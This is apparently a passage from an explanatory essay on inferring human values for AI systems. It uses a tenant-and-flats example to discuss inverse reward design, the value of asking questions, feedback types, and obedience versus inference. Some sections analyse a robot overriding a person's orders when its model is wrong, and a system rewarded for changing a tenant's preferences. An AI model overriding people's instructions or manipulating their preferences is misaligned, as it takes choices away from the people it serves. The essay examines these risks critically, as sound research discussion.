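Some people follow a simple rule because they value following it. A person who has made a promise or resolved to keep to a diet may refuse to weigh each case on its merits. Joe's resolution to eat healthily is partly like this. When he sees the cake, he has to decide both which food he would enjoy and whether this is an occasion for sticking to his resolution.

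Suppose a tenant has promised to live within walking distance of a sister, who lives near the tenant's work. This tenant makes the same choices as another who compares flats by their distance from work to save effort in choosing. If both move to a city where the sister doesn't live, the promise no longer applies, and we can infer almost nothing from the old choices about how much the first tenant minds commuting. A diet, by contrast, still applies after a move. What should carry over to a new environment depends on the reason for the rule, which the choices don't reveal.

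Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why ordinary reward functions handle promises badly. Such a function gives a number to each situation and action, and adds the numbers up over time:

total value = R(situation 1, action 1) + R(situation 2, action 2) + …

A utility function over current situations gives two tenants in the same flat the same number, even if only one of them broke a promise in order to live there. A programmer can fix this by including past promises in the description of the situation, but has to know in advance that they matter. A utility function over a person's whole history can account for promises, but, like Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, it can also fit any behaviour.

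Keeping a rule can look irrational because it means ignoring good reasons to make an exception. A trader can't always drain money from someone whose choices don't follow from consistent preferences, though this is a familiar worry. Infante and colleagues give the counterexample of a person who refuses every exchange, whatever they own. No preferences over the goods explain this behaviour, but no trader can profit from it.

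A system is also limited in what it can do for someone who values a rule. Bernheim and Rangel note that some features of a choice change when someone else makes it. If the tenant cares that the sister has family nearby, a system can keep the promise by picking the right flat. A system that hides the cake can keep Joe on his diet, but if he cares about resisting temptation himself, it removes what he valued about dieting.

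### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI. A person's preference only ranks one option above another. It leaves out the reasons for the ranking, which someone would need to judge a case that person has never faced. People also can't always trade their values against each other. In one example, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither and yet not think them equally good.

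The paper proposes modelling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines these judgments as far as the context allows, which may leave some options unranked, and then acts on the result. In the second step, a tenant would decide how much quiet makes up for a longer commute. An observer who assumes fixed weights assumes the tenant has already decided this.

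Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use reward learning only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other. Elsewhere, they want an AI system to follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. For a general assistant, that standard is the ideal of a good assistant. On this view, a correct transfer to the tenant's new city is whatever a good letting adviser would do there. That might include keeping the tenant's promise, and it would rule out steering the tenant towards flats that earn a commission.

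This would be a large change in practice. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their sample came from papers citing four influential works, at least three of which train models on human preferences, so the finding probably overstates how common this is across the field. It is still good evidence about the branch of research that shaped today's chatbots.

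Role norms are most convincing as limits on what a system may do with its guesses. The system still has to guess, because part of being a good adviser is working out what the client wants. Two excellent advisers could also disagree about whether to choose the flat that is only near or the one that is quiet and bright. Edelman and colleagues hope to do better with "thick models of value", which would record why people care about something as well as how they rank it, so that a system could apply the reason in a new situation. In the case of the tenant who made a promise, the reason is the information the system lacks. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

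## How should a system act when several readings of the choices fit?

A system that acts for the tenant in the new city has to pick a flat, whether or not the tenant has settled values. Two readings fit the tenant's old choices equally well. The tenant may add up values of 4, 2 and 1 for nearness, quiet and brightness, or may consider one attribute at a time, with values of 3, 2 and 2. The system can choose cautiously, ask the tenant or follow orders, and each option has a drawback.

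### Treating a stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar problem in which programmers write down the goal. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only lawns and dirt paths in mind, so her reward function doesn't properly account for lava, and a robot that takes it literally may drive through some. The paper suggests that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants in the environment she wrote it for. Inverse reward design is the task of inferring the intended reward from the written one.

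They assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would value in that environment:

P(written reward | true values) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it leads to there)

Here β represents how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true values.

Suppose β is 1. If Alice dislikes grass, going round the lawn is worth 5 to her and crossing it is worth 3, so she would write a penalty for grass 88% of the time. If she doesn't mind grass, going round is worth 4 and crossing is worth 5, so she would write the penalty 27% of the time. Seeing the penalty therefore multiplies the odds that she dislikes grass by about 3.3. But her environment contains no lava, so penalising lava wouldn't change the path. Alice was equally likely to include or omit that penalty whatever she thinks of lava, so the robot can't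 infer anything about her view of lava from its absence.

The same reasoning can apply to the tenant's rule. In the old market, the rule picked the best flat from every pair under both sets of values, so an observer who assumes only that the rule suited that market has no strong reason to prefer either set. The observer with the Boltzmann-rational model, however, became more and more confident in the set 4, 2 and 1.

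### Playing safe

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have Alice's robot sample value functions from those that remain plausible, then take the path with the best worst-case value. The robot can find one worst case for the whole path or a separate one for each step. The second method is more cautious and worked better, because it didn't need a single sampled function that gave every kind of terrain a low value.

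In a simulated test, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot entered the lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but for some new squares one sensor indicated the target and the other indicated grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors indicated.

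The method also worked when the robot had no label for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It did worse when a program first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target and the written reward used those labels. The robot then had to use the 50 numbers to find a reward that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. In the tenant's case, the system might reject every flat with a garden because no flat in the old city had one. The true values must also be among those the robot considers, but *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that these can include values the designer had no way of writing down.

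Caution doesn't help the system choose between the flats in the tenant's missing pair. Under one reading, the near-only flat is worth 4 and the quiet-and-bright flat is worth 3. Under the other, the values are swapped, so both flats have a worst case of 3. We can break the tie by measuring each flat against a reference point, but then the result depends on which one we choose. If the reference point is the near-only flat, the quiet-and-bright flat could be 1 unit worse, so a cautious system keeps the near-only flat. By the same reasoning, it keeps the quiet-and-bright flat if that is the reference point.

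Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this sensitivity and tried several reference points. The average of what the robot would have encountered in training worked best in their tests. For the tenant, the equivalent is the average flat chosen in the old market. Of the 27 flats the tenant chose there, 21 were near work and only 16 were bright. With that reference point, the system picks the near-only flat, so its safe default repeats the tenant's old shortcut.

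### What a question is worth

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask their designers follow-up questions. In the tenant's case, if the two readings are equally likely, either flat has a 50% chance of being 1 unit worse than the other, so choosing without asking has an expected loss of half a unit. A question that reliably reveals the right reading removes this loss, so it is worth asking if the tenant's time and annoyance amount to less than half a unit.

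If one reading is already 90% likely, the expected loss is only 0.1 units, so few questions are worth asking. But the system can reuse an answer, so if the same pair will turn up in 30 searches and the readings are equally likely, one question is worth up to 15 units.

This assumes that the answer reflects the tenant's values, but the answer may come from the same heuristic as the old choices. Suppose the system shows the tenant both flats and asks which to take. A tenant who adds up 4, 2 and 1 will pick the near-only flat. A tenant with values of 3, 2 and 2 will pick it too if they answer by the shortcut, and will pick the other flat if they stop to weigh everything. If r is the chance that this second tenant uses the shortcut, then

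value of asking = 0.5 × (1 − r)

At r = 0.5, the question is worth a quarter of a unit. Only the second tenant would pick the quiet-and-bright flat, so that choice identifies the tenant. If the tenant picks the near-only flat, the odds in favour of 4, 2 and 1 rise only to two to one. An answer that goes against the suspected rule is therefore much better evidence than one that follows it. At r = 1, the question is worthless, and a system that trusts the answer will stop looking for better evidence.

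It might help to ask the tenant a question they can't answer by applying the rule, such as how many extra minutes of commuting they would accept for a quiet flat. Whether that answer should outweigh their choices depends on which judgments count, which is disputed in the last section.

### Choosing what kind of feedback to ask for

A system can ask people to show it what to do, to compare two options or to stop it when it goes wrong. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues found that the most informative kind of feedback depends on β, which measures how reliably a person chooses. In their simulations, demonstrations revealed the most about people who choose reliably, but comparisons revealed more about people who make many mistakes, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback.

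A demonstration can be less informative than a choice between two options, because the person demonstrating chooses from many options and most of the possible mistakes reveal nothing about their preferences. Suppose a system is trying to learn whether a tenant prefers quiet or brightness. Of ten flats, one is quiet, one is bright and eight are neither. The tenant's favourite is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the tenant chooses Boltzmann-rationally with β = 1. If the tenant picks from all ten, 68% of picks will be one of the eight irrelevant flats. If the system offers only the quiet flat and the bright one, every answer is some evidence of which the tenant prefers.

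In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) reports an experiment in which demonstrations worked best early on and comparisons worked better later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues warn against generalizing this, because it fails when people find demonstrations hard to give.

One study estimated β by first giving people a known goal, and tested this on seven people who moved around a grid with slippery controls. The system learned better from demonstrations when it used the estimated β than when it assumed β was 1. Estimating β made no real difference for comparisons, which people found easy, but it helped particularly when the system could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The study was small, and its method for choosing feedback ignored the time and effort each question takes. In simulations, estimating β also helped with short-sighted people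 but not with over-optimistic ones.

The same calibration could mislead the system about the tenant. Suppose the tenant plays a game with known values of 3, 2 and 2 and uses the shortcut there too. The tenant picks the better flat in 25 of the 26 pairs that differ in value, which gives an estimated β of about 2. The system will then treat this tenant's comparisons as reliable. When it offers the missing pair and the tenant takes the near-only flat, the system will move from even odds to about seven to one in favour of 4, 2 and 1. But if the tenant always answers by the shortcut, that choice shouldn't change the odds at all.

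Sometimes asking a different kind of question avoids a known bias. Milli studies people who give in to temptation, using an economic model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which a person first chooses a menu and later chooses an item from it. Someone who takes cake whenever it is available may still prefer a menu with only fruit. Milli proves that an observer who ignores temptation can't use the items this person chooses to infer what they wanted beforehand, but can learn it by asking them to compare menus.

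The number of comparisons this takes grows roughly as n² log n with the number of items, n, or as n log n if an approximate answer will do. Going from 10 items to 100 therefore takes about 200 times as many comparisons, or about 20 times as many for an approximate answer. The method also assumes that people foresee their own temptation and are willing to guard against it, so it would fail with Evans and colleagues' naive donut eater and with Kőszegi and Rabin's candy eater.

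### Using one clear signal to interpret the rest

Companies that recommend posts can't question users about every click, but they may have one signal that is much easier to interpret than the others, such as a user clicking "don't show me this". *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) uses such a signal as an anchor. If a company knows how likely a user is to value a post given the anchor, it can work out how other behaviour, such as replies and shares, relates to value.

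As a simplified example, suppose users value half the posts they see and never value one they dismiss with "don't show me this". Suppose they also reply to dismissed posts as often as to other posts they don't value. If they reply to 12% of dismissed posts and 8% of all posts, they must reply to 4% of the posts they value, since 8 is the average of 12 and 4. A reply is then three times as likely on a post the user doesn't value, perhaps because people reply to argue. A system that counted every reply as a sign of interest would mistake evidence that a user doesn't value a post for evidence that they do.

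The researchers used their method on Twitter for millions of users. They used a qualitative analysis to check whether it captured value, which is weaker evidence than showing that users were better off. The method also depends on the anchor meaning what the researchers think it means. A hurried dismissal could easily carry the same bias as the hurried choices in Agan and colleagues' film experiment.

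For the tenant, an anchor might be an instruction never to show flats on a main road. A tenant who cared only about nearness would have no reason to give it. The instruction is therefore good evidence that quiet matters to the tenant, but it doesn't show whether quiet and brightness together outweigh nearness.

### When obedience beats inference

The simplest policy is to do what the person says. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives one example that supports this policy and one that counts against it. A self-driving car should give way when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

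In one model, a person who knows what they want gives a robot an order at each step, sometimes a mistaken one. The robot can obey, or it can estimate the person's values from all the orders so far and do what those values recommend. If the robot has the right model of the person, acting on the average of its beliefs about the person's values provably never does worse in expectation than always obeying. The robot does better this way unless the person always gives the best order, in which case it always obeys.

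This advantage can disappear when the model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models left out some features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Suppose a system's model doesn't include brightness, and the tenant asks for a flat whose only good point is that it is bright. The system finds no reason to choose this flat, so it treats the request as a mistake and overrides it. Considering too many features is safer than considering too few, because robots that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

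Milli and colleagues also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order, such as the first ten. For each order, the robot checks whether values fitted to that order alone would have led it to choose the ordered action. If the check often fails, the robot is probably missing features and should keep obeying. In their simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and worsened them only slightly when none were.

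The tenant's system would pass the check despite having the wrong values, because additive weights of 4, 2 and 1 explain all of the tenant's orders. A system that uses those weights will never disobey.

If the tenant may have used the shortcut, a system could override their order for the near-only flat. If the shortcut reading has probability p, overriding gains 1 unit with probability p and loses 1 otherwise. The average gain is 2p − 1, which is zero at even odds and 0.6 units at 80%. But p comes from the system's own model, which may be wrong. A mistaken override also leaves the tenant worse off than if they had chosen alone, which obeying the order never does. This seems a good reason to require much better than even odds before overriding anyone.

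OpenAI takes a position between literal obedience and silent inference in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls for models that understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the spec explains how a model should use conversations and memories as evidence of what people intend and prefer.

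The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can say so and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

Under this approach, a system told to find a flat near work would look for one, mention the quiet and bright flat across town, and leave the choice to the tenant. This is a better policy than overriding the order because it takes only a moment of the tenant's attention and points out what the shortcut leaves out. It works less well if the instruction itself came from the shortcut, since someone who searches by nearness will ask for a flat near work. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers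 too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy because most people can guess what the sender would regret, while few could guess which flat this tenant would regret.

### When the system changes the choices it learns from

Any policy a system follows becomes part of the person's environment. Suppose the tenant's system settles on 4, 2 and 1 and shows a quiet-and-bright flat only when no near flat is available. The tenant will then never choose between the two kinds. The new city offers this choice, which the old market lacked, but the system removes it, so the tenant's later choices can't correct the error. A cautious system that avoids unfamiliar flats has the same problem.

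At even odds, the system can avoid this by showing both flats, or by alternating between them when it has to choose alone. Both flats have the same expected loss, so alternating loses nothing on average. As one reading becomes more likely, alternating becomes increasingly worse than choosing the flat that suits that reading. The system should also record which flats it showed and in what order. Otherwise it may later treat a flat the tenant never saw as one the tenant rejected, as in Freedman and colleagues' peanut example.

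People may also change their behaviour because they know a system is learning from it. A tenant might click on quiet flats they don't want, to teach the system that quiet matters to them. Milli shows that it is more robust to assume people are simply pursuing what they want than to assume they are teaching, even when some of them are teaching.

The system can also change what people want, which is a harder problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing those preferences. Suppose a tenant values nearness at 3, quiet at 2 and brightness at 2, and living in a near-only flat once would raise the value of nearness to 5 by making a short commute feel essential. Over ten choices, a system that always picks quiet-and-bright flats scores 10 × 4 = 40. One that always picks near-only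 flats scores 3 the first time and 5 each time after that, for a total of 48. If the system counts satisfaction at the time of each choice, it does best by changing the tenant's values. By the tenant's original values, the near-only flats would total only 30.

A system that looks only one choice ahead would pick the quiet-and-bright flat, because 4 is more than 3. The researchers find that limiting how far ahead a system plans can reduce unwanted influence, but only partly. Judging outcomes by the tenant's original values would remove the reward for changing them, but it would ignore anything the tenant learned from living on a noisy street. The researchers compared eight ways of defining a system's goal when preferences change, and found that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.
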